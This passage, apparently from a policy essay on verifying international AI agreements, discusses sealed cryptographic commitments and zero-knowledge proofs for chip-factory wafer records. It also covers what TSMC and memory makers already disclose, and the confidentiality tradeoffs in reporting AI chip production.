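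The company now reveals only the sums, which are 8 wafers and *r* = 6. The verifier calculates 2<sup>8</sup> × 3<sup>6</sup> = 186,624, which also leaves a remainder of 2. The total is therefore consistent with the sealed records, and the verifier has not seen either lot. Real systems use far larger numbers, so nobody can find a different total that fits.

The company could record wafers by product type by publishing one commitment per type for every exposed lot. For 24 accelerator wafers, it would seal the number 24 under accelerators and 0 under every other type. The random numbers in these commitments make them look alike. The company would then have to prove that the number matches the scanner's signed record and that the type matches the registry. It would use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that this is true without revealing anything else. A second proof could show that the total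 was below the quota without revealing the total.

Nobody appears to have built such a system for a chip factory, but cryptocurrencies use proofs about small sealed numbers every day. The computing would be modest. At Patel's figure of 591,000 passes per scanner a year, 314 scanners would expose about 7.4 million lots of 25 wafers. If the proof for each lot took one second, a single computer could do a year's proofs in about 86 days. Writing the software and convincing rival governments that it had no hidden flaws would take much more effort.

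Proofs about whole layouts would be far harder, because a mask file can be hundreds of gigabytes. There is early work on smaller designs. *BlindMarket* (2026) describes a way for a company to check a circuit block before buying it, without a trusted third party. The method keeps both the seller's design and the buyer's selection private. According to the paper, poor scalability had limited an earlier approach to checking hardware.

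In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that many of the technologies for monitoring AI computing confidentially "have yet to be built or stress-tested", though they find several approaches promising. They also worry that verification without safeguards could leak secrets or concentrate power.

Sealing the records would also prevent the verifier from noticing that one mask had far more exposures than its pellicles could survive, or that a small designer had ordered millions of large dies, as Sophgo did. The company could unseal suspicious records on request, but an inspector who sees only sealed numbers has less reason to be suspicious. A workable compromise might be to seal the customer, recipe and dose, but let on-site auditors see the mask identifiers and wafer counts.

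### What chipmakers already disclose

Several outsiders already see parts of the data. Foundries let customers follow the progress of their own lots. ASML's engineers need some scanner logs to repair the machines. The US foundry rule requires quarterly reports on certain designers' AI chips, including how many the foundry sold.

TSMC also publishes a good deal itself. Every quarter, it reports its revenue by process and by market, including smartphones and high-performance computing. In January 2025, it said AI accelerators had brought in close to a mid-teens percentage of its 2024 revenue. Its 2023 accounts list two unnamed customers with 25% and 11% of revenue, which analysts quickly took to be Apple and Nvidia.

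This makes it hard to argue that a yearly AI share for the whole company is a vital secret. TSMC would reveal little more than it has already chosen to publish, although outsiders could learn more about its costs from a share of scanner-hours than from a share of revenue. SK hynix's 2021 submission suggests that memory makers could also accept giving confidential totals by industry.

The objection is much stronger for individual records. Today, each outsider sees only part of this information. A customer knows about its own wafers but not its rivals', and ASML presumably knows more about a scanner's condition than about the product it is printing. A central database of full exposure records would combine this information for every manufacturer, and one leak or bribed official could expose it all. That is a good reason to keep the full records in the factories and give the verifier only hashes,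 totals and the right to check the records.

Even then, memory makers would risk more than foundries. A foundry's published AI share combines orders from many designers, whereas an HBM total from SK hynix would show how much of its own product it makes. Because there are only three major HBM makers, each could subtract its own output from a global total and learn a lot about the other two. The verifier may therefore have to keep HBM totals confidential, or publish them only as part of all AI production.
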